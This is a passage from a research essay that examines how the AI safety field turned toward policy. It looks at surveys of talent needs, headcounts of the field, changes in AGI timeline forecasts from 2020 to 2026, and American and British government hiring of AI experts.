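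Surveys of employers go back further. In 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), respondents mentioned government and policy experts 23 times as a need of the whole community, more than any other skill, but only six times as a need of their own organisations. Leaders gave a similar answer in 2018, according to *Survey of EA org leaders about what skills and experience*, and the 2019 results were much the same.

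People often complained about a shortage of policy experts years before the policy turn, but most of them did not plan to hire any. Similarly, the 2018 career ranking put policy first when the field had few jobs. A stated need for policy experts is therefore weak evidence of vacancies.

In 2023, Justen, Base and Li sent a survey to 54 AI safety experts before a meeting of leaders in effective altruism, and 19 replied. About five thought the next few months were an especially good time to influence policy, while about eight preferred a steadier pace because they expected good opportunities for another five to ten years. Those who favoured a sprint cited short timelines as well as the coming British summit and the American election. With so few replies, the counts are weak evidence of how common each view was, but the reasons suggest that people in the field could accept both explanations.

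Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* put similar questions to 25 people at the following year's meeting. Neither survey shows what employers wanted in 2021.

General labour-market data are no better a substitute, because they count people who use AI. Cyprus Mail's *AI skills demand hits record high despite broader UK hiring slump* (2026) reports that 9.4 per cent of British job postings mentioned AI or related tools at the end of June 2026. That figure would include an advertisement for a marketing assistant who can use a chatbot, while one for a lawyer to draft AI rules might be hard to find among thousands of others. CSET's *AI hiring is hard but that doesn’t mean there’s a skills gap* found no evidence of a shortage in less technical AI roles, but it covered the wider economy, where very few of those roles involve governance.

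Headcounts at least cover the people who work in AI safety. McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) put the field at about 300 technical and 100 non-technical researchers in September 2022. McAleese's update, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), gives about 600 people in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, which includes policy, governance and advocacy. On these figures, the number of people in technical work doubled in three years while the number in non-technical work grew fivefold, raising the non-technical share of the field from 25 to 45 per cent.

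This looks like the clearest numerical evidence of the policy turn, but the 2022 figure is very uncertain. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* reworked McAleese's data and put the number of people in AI governance and strategy at 36 to 193, with 90 per cent confidence. Another method gave 48 to 268. A reader commenting on the 2022 estimate objected that the Future of Life Institute seemed to have only about two researchers, and that one person at a Cambridge centre appeared twice.

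The 2025 figure, by contrast, is too broad. It includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where a staff member thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant.

The list behind the 2025 estimate gives each organisation's founding year and current size, which allows a different comparison. Organisations founded by the end of 2022 account for 294 of the 489 non-technical staff on the list. If we assume that every organisation has been its current size since it was founded, non-technical work grew by about two-thirds after 2022 and technical work by about half, so the large difference between the two nearly disappears.

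That assumption leaves out any growth inside older organisations, so it probably understates the change. Comparing 100 with 500 probably overstates it, because McAleese seems to have counted more broadly in 2025. Non-technical work has very likely grown faster, but we can't say by how much.

Staffing at the newer organisations on the list does suggest government demand, though mostly outside the United States. Organisations founded since the start of 2023 have 195 non-technical staff, and 85 of them work at three government bodies: 50 at the European AI Office, 25 at the UK AI Security Institute and 10 at its American counterpart.

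## When forecasts of advanced AI changed

Career rankings, fellowships and job counts help date AI safety's turn to policy. Changes in forecasts are harder to date, partly because nearly every forecaster answers a different question. One predicts when economic growth will explode, another when a machine will beat people at every task, and a third when an AI company would rather do without its human researchers. It also matters whose forecast changed, because a funder can act on its own forecast immediately, while the average forecast of several thousand machine learning researchers affects grants only if grantmakers take notice of it.

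### Cotra's estimate for Open Philanthropy

The forecast most closely tied to funding came from Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, which asked her to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes her report as 169 pages long and likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. She did most of the work between May 2019 and July 2020 and posted a draft that September.

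In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the AXRP podcast, Cotra explained how she had made Open Philanthropy's comparison with the Industrial Revolution precise. She counted AI as transformative only if it made economic growth ten times faster, so that an economy that now doubles about every 25 years would double every two and a half.

She used estimates of the human brain's computation to set the size of an AI model that might match it. She then used scaling laws, which relate a model's size to the data it needs, to work out how much computation the training would take and when somebody could afford it. She put the chance that training would be affordable at 10 per cent by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100, though a developer would still have to build the system. Her personal median was about 2050.

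Some people in AI safety already expected AI much sooner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, rejected Cotra's method, and Astral Codex Ten reports that he had given the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. People with that view had little need to revise their forecasts, so if changing forecasts caused the turn to policy, they mostly did so through people whose views were closer to Cotra's.

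Cotra published new forecasts on 2 August 2022, according to the list of later posts under her *Draft report on AI timelines*. Four months before ChatGPT's release, she moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She raised the probability of its arrival by 2036 from 15 to 35 per cent, and by 2050 from 50 to 60 per cent.

The change was larger for the near future than the median suggests. The probability of arrival by 2036 had risen from 15 to 35 per cent, which tripled the odds from 15:85 to 35:65. The odds of arrival by 2050 had risen by only half. Someone deciding what to fund in the next few years would have had more reason to care about the 2036 forecast.

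Her most important reason was that by 2022 she thought AI would only need to automate most of the work of AI research, because this would speed up the rest. In 2020 she had imagined that it would need to perform almost all the tasks of people who work remotely, especially scientific research. In her simplified example, if developers needed ten more years to build an AI scientist and then got AI that made their work ten times faster, they would need only one year. She had also come to think that kinds of training that needed less computation might be enough, and progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted.

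Other evidence had pushed her estimate later. New research suggested that a model of a given size needed more training data than she had assumed, and companies had been slower to turn language models into products than she expected. The release of ChatGPT weakened the second reason within months.

Cotra described this as a gradual change over two years and warned that her numbers were volatile. The change therefore can't be dated more precisely than between mid-2020 and August 2022, and colleagues could have heard about it before the public did. Readers noticed that she gave 10 per cent by 2026 and 15 per cent by 2030, which left only five percentage points for those four years and then twenty for the six years after that. Cotra agreed that the figure for 2026 looked a bit too high.

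Cotra's personal estimate isn't evidence of what the people who approved grants believed, but others had also changed their forecasts. She wrote that very short timelines had become much more common on LessWrong, a forum popular in AI safety. The list under her draft includes two other posts from September 2022, *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* and an announcement of the AI Worldview Prize from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by FTX. At least two large funders were therefore taking a public interest in such questions before ChatGPT was released.

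### Researchers moved later

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys researchers who have recently published at leading machine learning conferences. It mainly asks when high-level machine intelligence will be feasible, which it defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents must assume that science continues without major disruption, and must count the technology as feasible even if nobody adopts it. AI Impacts separately asks when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, which it calls full automation of labour.

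The 2016 sample size comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the other figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
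| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The main date moved by one year in the six years to 2022, then by thirteen years in little more than a year. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from late 2019 in which researchers also gave a 50 per cent chance by 2060, which supports the view that forecasts were stable before 2022. The forecast of a small group who had also answered in 2016 moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant.

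AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* came out on 4 August 2022, two days after Cotra, a researcher at the field's largest funder, reported that her timeline had shortened by ten years. The hundreds of machine learning researchers surveyed reported almost no change, so a person who relied on the survey would have had no reason to hurry.

The thirteen-year change can't be dated precisely. ChatGPT, GPT-4, two widely publicised open letters about AI safety and the first serious moves toward regulation all came between the two surveys, and a respondent in October 2023 could have been reacting to any of them. The results also took time to appear. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) linked to a preprint by late January 2024. Before the results came out, people in AI safety might have noticed that researchers were starting to expect faster progress, but they could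 not have acted on the figure of 2047.

### How far the wording matters

AI Impacts asked half of its respondents for the years when the chance of advanced AI would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. It gave the other half fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the chance by each. In 2023, answers to the first question implied a 50 per cent chance by 2040, while answers to the second implied a 50 per cent chance by 2057. This 17-year gap is larger than the whole change between the surveys.

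Wording probably didn't cause that change, because both surveys used the same two versions of the question. Even the version that produced later forecasts gave 34 years, less than the combined figure of 37 years in 2022. Grace and colleagues also tested the change among people who got the first wording and found it highly significant (p = .0001).

The gap between tasks and occupations is much wider. If machines can do every task better than people, they can presumably do every job, yet respondents put the first at 2047 and full automation of labour at 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the 69-year difference. The two questions went to different people, 1,714 for tasks and 774 for occupations, and the second group had first considered particular jobs such as surgeon and truck driver. Someone could quote either date from the survey, depending on whether they wanted to show that researchers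 expect AI soon or much later.

The 2047 date also depends on statistical choices. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year when the average reached 50 per cent, so 2047 is not a typical respondent's answer. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. Adamczewski's preferred summary gives equal weight to tasks and occupations and reports the median expert, who thought automation of everything 20 per cent likely by 2048 and 80 per cent likely by 2103. The middle half of experts' probabilities for 2048 ranged from 1 to 60 per cent.

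Forecasts for narrower tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry, researchers expected 21 earlier and 11 later, with an average shift of one year earlier. Compared with 2016, they had moved their forecasts later for 15 of 18 tasks. Forecasts for tasks expected within ten years have less room to move than forecasts for an event decades away, but the small change suggests that 2023 may not have been a complete reversal of opinion.

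*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the problem that people who are optimistic about AI may also be more likely to become AI researchers or answer surveys about it. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. They also recruited from four more publication venues in 2023, but researchers from those venues gave similar answers to the others. A different mix of respondents is therefore unlikely to explain much of the thirteen-year change in the forecast.

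### Metaculus and individual forecasters

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, had two main questions about when AGI would arrive, one with a fairly easy set of tests and one with harder tests that included robotics. Users can change their forecasts on any day, so the site is better than an annual survey for dating a change. The combined forecasts on both questions moved to earlier dates over 2022 and 2023, and this shift was under way by the spring of 2022. This fits what a reader of Cotra's August revision said, that Cotra, people at MIRI and Metaculus users argued in very different ways but tended to give similar median years. Metaculus users choose to forecast, and many follow the same forums as people in AI safety, so their agreement with Cotra is not really independent.

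*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that forecasts kept changing after ChatGPT, tracking a set of named forecasters from 2023 to 2026. Their predicted dates generally became earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in the first months of 2026. The sample consists of people who care enough about timelines to publish them, and they define AGI differently, so the direction of each change is more useful than the average date.

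Forecasters close to AI safety began changing their forecasts before ChatGPT's release and continued afterwards. Of the large changes, only the one among surveyed researchers clearly came in the autumn of 2022 or later.

### Forecasts in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, career advisers' forecasts had moved further from survey results. In *The case for AGI by 2030*, published that March, Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI within five years. A commenter replied that surveyed AI researchers expected the automation of all jobs only by 2116, and that the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predicting events) in another survey expected AGI by 2081. 80,000 Hours adopted its focus on AGI in the same month as Todd's article.

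A month later, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a future in which AI became superhuman within about three years. Many readers took 2027 as the predicted year. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that it had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. During 2025, most forecasters in the *Visualization* changed to later dates, and only Todd changed to an earlier one.

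Forecasts changed direction again in 2026, this time moving earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 because AI had improved at programming faster than expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

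The next update was much larger. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, who had previously expected it soonest of the group, had put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at 50 per cent. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused around 80 per cent of the acceleration. Even in the most aggressive of the forecasters' August models, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4 per cent.

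Others thought this went too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of such a system in 2027 below 50 per cent, though not far below. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that METR had studied the automation of AI research, whereas sceptics mostly doubt the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that is better than experts at everything. Mowshowitz also complained that many people were only now making changes they should have made months earlier. If that is right, forecasts can be published well after the evidence that justified them appeared.

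A broader panel changed its forecasts much less. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers its answers from 20 April to 11 May. The report defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panellists predicted whether more than half of them would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and if so, when.

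The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance, and a median year of 2050 if it happened. Superforecasters gave the same chance and 2047. Because these years assume that it happens, they are earlier than the years by which its overall chance reaches 50 per cent. For experts, the overall chance by 2050 is only 40 per cent (80 per cent of 50 per cent). It reaches 50 per cent in the year when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent (50 divided by 80). Experts gave conditional chances of 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, so that year is about 2057.

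Asking people what a panel will think adds a complication. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute had already revised its report on an earlier round after readers found that the report had misdescribed such a question.

The panel forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, 8 a technology of the century and 9 a technology of the millennium. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public. The public also expected AI to take longer to succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours. Its median date was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters.

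### How the forecasts did

Recent events have supported shorter timelines. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd, who expected more progress than most panellists, forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94 per cent by September.

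Surveyed researchers' forecasts about mathematics were even less accurate. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, according to its *FAQ*. Todd reports that the median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In October 2026 he wrote that AI seemed to have solved such a problem the month before, although formal validation could take several years.

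Todd chose which forecasts to score and was one of the people being judged, though he counted his own misses. Most of the questions also covered only a year or two, and a forecaster who is right about next year's benchmarks can still be wrong about AGI. Whether the forecasts were accurate matters less here than whether people believed them, since a funder could have moved money in 2022 because of a short timeline even if that timeline was wrong.

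The table lists the main updates by publication date. Where the old value is missing, the forecasters had published no earlier answer to the same question.

| Published | Source | Question | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | *Forecasting AI Progress*, researchers who answered twice | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2062 (in 2016) | 2076 (in 2019) |
| 2 August 2022 | Cotra, at Open Philanthropy | 50% chance of transformative AI | About 2050 | About 2040 |
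| 2 August 2022 | Cotra, at Open Philanthropy | Chance of transformative AI by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| 4 August 2022 | AI Impacts, surveyed researchers | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | AI Impacts, surveyed researchers | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2060 | 2047 |
| January 2024 | AI Impacts, surveyed researchers | 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2164 | 2116 |
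| 2 April 2026 | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Kokotajlo's median for AI that a company would keep over all its software engineers | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| June 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Level of AI's impact by 2040 | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| June 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Median year for AGI, if it comes before 2100 | – | 2050 |
| 10 November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace a company's human researchers | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) | Probably in 2027 (all the forecasters) |

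## When governments began to want AI expertise

Governments' decisions are easier to date than forecasts because laws, executive orders and budgets are dated, but it is harder to judge how much demand for AI expertise each decision shows. An official who complains about a lack of AI expertise, a senator who takes a fellow for free and an agency that pays for a new post all want help with AI, but they give up very different amounts to get it.

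### Three measures of demand

The three measures of government demand for AI expertise, from weakest to strongest, are officials' statements, their acceptance of fellows they don't have to pay, and the posts they fund. Statements are the weakest because officials lose nothing by saying that they lack expertise, and they may be arguing for a bigger budget.

An office's decision to accept a free fellow is weak evidence of how much it values the fellow's work. Suppose that supervising a fellow costs an office the equivalent of $15,000 a year. The office gains by accepting anyone whose work is worth more than that. To hire the same person at the $113,000 that Horizon offered its 2026 fellows, the office would have to value the work at more than $128,000. When it accepts a free fellow, we can't tell whether it thinks the work is worth $20,000 or $200,000. An office that hires nobody may still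 badly want a specialist but have no room in its budget.

Some officials have sought out experts rather than just accepting those who apply. In *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), the AI and Tech Talent Task Force, a group of White House and agency officials, described placements under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the law behind Horizon's fellowships, as "excellent, but underutilized". It suggested that the President ask outside institutions to use and fund more of them. In December 2025, the American government's AI testing centre invited experts to join either through federal hiring or as guest researchers, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

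A funded post may have little to do with AI safety, as with many of the executive branch's AI fellowships, so we need to know what each post was for as well as who paid for it.

### Calls for expertise before ChatGPT

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, and the former Google executive Eric Schmidt chaired it. CSET quotes its instructions to help the United States develop AI for its "national security and defense needs". The commission, which saw China as the main competitor, published its final report in March 2021, twenty months before ChatGPT's release.

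Talent was one of the report's four main subjects. In *Technical Talent in Government*, NSCAI's commissioners wrote that the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies had an "alarming talent deficit", which they considered the greatest obstacle to the country being "AI-ready by 2025". That year was a deadline for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, not a forecast of when AI would transform society.

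Mignon Clyburn, one of the commissioners, said that interviews with hundreds of officials had produced two consistent messages, according to The Well News' *NSCAI Urges Creation of US Digital Service Academy, Digital Reserve Corps*. Officials said that the government had too few people with digital skills and that its leaders did not properly understand what AI could and couldn't do. Schmidt spoke of a "huge talent deficit", Federal News Network reported.

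They thought the biggest obstacle was the difficulty technologists in government had doing meaningful work with modern tools, not low pay. They also rejected the argument that agencies should manage projects and leave all the development to contractors, because an agency with no experts of its own would eventually be unable to judge what it was buying.

They proposed giving each large department a digital corps, modelled on the Army's Medical Corps, with its own rules for promotion and training. A civilian reserve would bring in technologists for at least 38 days a year. A new university, modelled on the five military academies, would train civilians for government. Defense One (2021) lists other proposals, including a White House council on technology chaired by the vice president and $32 billion a year for non-defence research by 2026.

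The commissioners also recommended wider use of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, about five months before Open Philanthropy began taking questions about a fellowship that relied on the same law. The fellowship's founders could therefore cite an official body that wanted more such placements, though their own reasons for caring about AI were different.

The commission used strong language, but it could only make recommendations. By then, Congress had created its own technology fellowship with the Department of Defense, which shows that some legislators were willing to act on similar concerns.

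The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 went further by authorising the National Science Foundation to run an AI scholarship scheme, which would fund students who agreed to work in government afterwards. In April 2024, some twenty months later, the AI and Tech Talent Task Force was still recommending that the foundation set up the scheme, "pending the availability of funds", so it had not yet produced any officials.

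In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The rules created work for people who understand AI hardware, since someone has to decide which chips are powerful enough to control, but did not create positions for them. The bureau that administers the rules later took a Horizon fellow, which suggests that it welcomed free help.

Export controls show how people from AI safety could meet a demand for expertise that had nothing to do with their own concerns. Officials wanted to slow China's military, while many people in AI safety supported the same controls because computing power is one of the few parts of AI development that a government can easily restrict. Someone who took a job working on export controls because of AI safety could still do exactly what the officials wanted.

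American officials had been asking for AI expertise for well over a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They wanted it mainly for defence and competition with China, and concern about catastrophic accidents played little part.

### The talent surge

In the autumn of 2023, senators held nine closed AI Insight Forums to hear from company executives, researchers and campaigners before writing legislation. Senators who spent whole mornings listening clearly felt they had something to learn. But each forum provided advice for only a day, and an office could attend all nine without hiring anyone.

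President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. The order covered safety tests for powerful models, civil rights and competition, among other subjects, and launched a "National AI Talent Surge" to recruit specialists. The surge was the first broad American effort that met the strongest measure of demand.

Recruitment became easier as well as more urgent. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring rules, let agencies hire for many AI posts without the usual rating and ranking of candidates. Agencies used this power in about 30 per cent of AI job announcements. They could also make temporary appointments of up to four years.

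The task force reported the first five months of results. The changes in applications are relative to each route's own earlier recruitment rounds or periods.

| Route into government | Change in AI applicants | AI hires, 30 October 2023 to 31 March 2024 | Planned, April to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Digital Service | +2,325% | 1 | 7 |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | +604% | 21 | 13 |
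| US Digital Corps | +176% | 0 | 52 |
| Direct hiring by agencies | About +200% | More than 150 | – |
| Total | About +288% | More than 172 | More than 72 |

AI job applications to the US Digital Service, a White House team of senior technologists, rose to about 24 times their earlier level, but the team had hired one AI specialist by the end of March. Applications are therefore weak evidence of the government's demand for AI expertise.

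The hires are better evidence, but agencies reported their own numbers and the category was broad. "AI and AI-enabling" roles included lawyers, programme managers and the recruiters who would find more AI staff. The surge aimed to use AI in public services, make and enforce rules for AI, and support research. Only the second of these aims is close to AI governance, and the task force did not break down its total by aim.

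One of its leading examples was a corps of fifty technologists at the Department of Homeland Security. They were to make air travel easier, improve border security, combat child sexual abuse and defend against cyberattacks. An alignment expert could have helped with some of this, but nobody designed the jobs with alignment in mind.

Agencies planned to hire over 500 more AI specialists by September 2025, and said they currently needed at least 350 beyond that. If those figures are right, the agencies planned to fill only about 60 per cent of the posts they said they needed. In a small survey of 161 federal employees at 36 agencies, over half thought their organisations lacked the right positions to build, manage or buy AI.

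That total excluded the Department of Defense, which alone planned to hire more than 9,000 people for AI and AI-enabling roles by the 2025 fiscal year, roughly eighteen times as many as all the other agencies together. It was also the department that 80,000 Hours, the field's main career adviser, was most wary of. In *AI policy in the US government*, a guide for people who want to reduce AI risk, 80,000 Hours staff warn that defence work has significant potential for harm and say they have not recommended many jobs there.

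Progress seems to have slowed after the first few months. The government had made about 172 AI hires by the end of March 2024. CDO Magazine's *White House Achieves 200 AI Hires in Push for 500 by 2025* (2024) reports just over 200 by about 1 August. The figures are minimums, and a large class of the Digital Corps, the early-career programme, was due to start that month. Denise Zheng of Accenture Federal Services, a government contractor, told Government Executive (2024) that the numbers were impressive given the competition for AI talent from technology companies, drug companies and universities.

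### Chief AI officers and the American institute

In March 2024 the White House budget office required agencies to name a chief AI officer, a senior official responsible for how the agency uses AI. An agency could give the title to an official it already employed, such as its chief information officer, if that person knew enough about AI, so the requirement did not necessarily create a new post. The President's 2025 budget request included $70 million for responsible AI work at agencies and for establishing these officers, so some of the role still depended on money Congress had not yet approved.

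Congress's auditors at GAO checked 13 of the order's management and talent requirements that were due by the end of March 2024, and reported in *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) that the government had met them all. The requirements included setting up the task force and a White House AI council. Meeting them shows that the administration took the order seriously, but gives little evidence of how many experts it employed.

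The US AI Safety Institute was much closer to the concerns of AI safety. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency in the Commerce Department, to test advanced models and write guidance on their risks. It wanted people who could find dangerous capabilities in a model, work AI safety researchers were already doing. The institute was tiny compared with the talent surge, and its British counterpart soon far outgrew it.

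### The British taskforce

The British government had almost no expertise in frontier AI in early 2023. When the investor Ian Hogarth arrived in June to chair a new taskforce on advanced AI, he found one researcher with frontier experience in a department of about 1,500 civil servants. Nitarshan Rajkumar had paused a PhD to join in April. The government gave the taskforce an initial £100 million, and Hogarth reported to both the Prime Minister and the technology secretary.

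Hogarth wrote the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023) after 11 weeks. He measured success by the team's combined years of experience at the frontier of AI, which had risen from Rajkumar's three to more than 50. By 30 October the total was 150 years (Hogarth, 2023). Combined experience can make a small team look large, since five people with ten years each have the same total as 25 people with two. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) later gave a headcount of more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024.

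The taskforce recruited directly from AI safety. Its early researchers included people who had worked at Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, all of which work on reducing risks from advanced AI. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, sat on its advisory board. Hogarth wanted the researchers to find out whether new models could make cyberattacks easier or help someone build a biological weapon.

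This is the best example supporting the demand explanation. A government used its own money to hire people from AI safety to work on severe risks, and it had trouble finding enough of them. Computer Weekly reports that the hardest part of building the taskforce was persuading leading researchers to join the government, because companies offered them much more money. Britain had unfilled jobs for researchers not long before American agencies received more applications than they could use.

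Yet Hogarth also gave reasons that resemble the forecast explanation. He quoted Schmidt's May 2023 remark that nobody in government could get AI right, and replied that this could not be true if society was to cope with "this rate of progress in AI". He wrote that time was "of the essence", partly because Britain would host the first AI safety summit in eight weeks. The summit was a political deadline, but many forecasters shared his worry about the pace of progress. The British decision looks like a case where advances in AI both created government demand and shortened people's timelines.

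After the summit in November 2023, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute accounts for more than half of the public-sector AI safety postings on the 80,000 Hours job board, many of them for researchers.

### The American reversal

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, which ended the talent surge as a presidential priority. On the same day he turned the US Digital Service, one of the surge's recruitment routes, into the US DOGE Service, the base for Elon Musk's campaign to cut the federal government.

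The cuts reached NIST, the agency that housed the AI Safety Institute. Kevin Stine, who runs NIST's information technology laboratory, said in early 2026 that the agency had lost more than 700 positions since Trump took office, mostly through voluntary departures. CyberScoop reports that Stine's laboratory had lost about 89 people and had 289. If 289 is the number left, the laboratory lost nearly a quarter of its staff. Most of the 700 did not work on AI safety, so the figure reflects cuts across the agency rather than the number of AI posts lost.

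The institute survived and much of its testing continued, but its new name dropped the word "safety". In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would be industry's main point of contact in government for testing AI systems (NIST, 2025).

Some recruits from the surge also seem to have stayed. The Digital Corps graduated its largest class yet in July 2026 (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*), and its fellowships normally end in a permanent federal job. They last two years, so this class presumably started in August 2024, under Biden.

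### Federal and state demand in late 2026

In December 2025 the Trump administration began hiring technologists again with the launch of Tech Force, a programme to bring 1,000 early-career specialists into agencies for two years. TMTPost's *Trump Admin. Launches New Initiative to Hire 1,000 Specialists for AI* gives expected salaries of about $150,000 to $200,000 and links the programme to competition with China, much the same motive as in 2021.

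Tech Force was slow to fill. OPM hoped to place most of the first cohort by the end of March 2026 but only began offering candidates to agencies in about April. By May it had hired roughly 200 people, of whom 10 had started work, and by June about 60 had started. On 17 November OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said that "just about 500 engineers" were working in agencies, half the original goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

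Officials blamed familiar problems with federal hiring. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said that bringing in new staff took a long time even after they had been chosen. Pete Waterman, who runs a federal programme for approving cloud services, wrote that the legal preference for veterans had made hiring difficult, and was temporarily put on leave for writing this. OPM replied that agencies were "hungry for this talent" and that it would reach its goal. If the delays were mostly administrative, the number of people who had started work understates how many the agencies wanted.

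Federal demand for people who can build things with AI is strong, and the administration has kept adding to the programme. *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent* (Graham, 2026) describes a defence branch of Tech Force. According to *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative* (Jamison, 2026), the branch will recruit hundreds of engineers with skills in AI, automation and data. In August, OPM told agencies to put technology recruitment at the centre of their staffing plans and set a goal for a third of outside hires to be early in their careers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*).

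Demand is much less certain for people who can judge whether AI is safe. The American testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has six teams. On 30 September 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed all six as "not hiring at this time".

The centre has also had trouble keeping leaders. It hired and fired a director within days in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research and that its officials were recently asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear political interference with its findings, while others hope the move will bring it more money and attention.

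The centre may get more money. According to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), the administration asked Congress to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year, while proposing to cut NIST as a whole by 28 per cent, not counting projects that individual members of Congress had added to the previous budget. An increase of that size during a general cut is a good sign that the administration considers the centre a priority. The stated purposes include spreading American AI abroad, analysing Chinese models, and testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats.

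Congress and the White House have both shown more interest since then. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would put the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). In October the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, took charge of a task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026). Either can lead to jobs, but neither had funded any by then.

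In the House, Representative Nathaniel Moran's planned AI post is still the only sign of a member paying for a full-time specialist.

There is less evidence about the states. 80,000 Hours recommends considering jobs in California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington, because states act faster than the federal government and their jobs attract less competition. Low competition might mean that states have created many posts, or that few people in AI safety have thought of applying. A federal law that overrides state rules could make some of this state work pointless.

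Britain has been steadier. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, about eight times the American centre's current budget. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread over three years, that would raise the institute's annual budget by about 60 per cent. The institute's job board had only eight listings that month, and at least four of them only invited expressions of interest, so the new money had not yet led to new vacancies.

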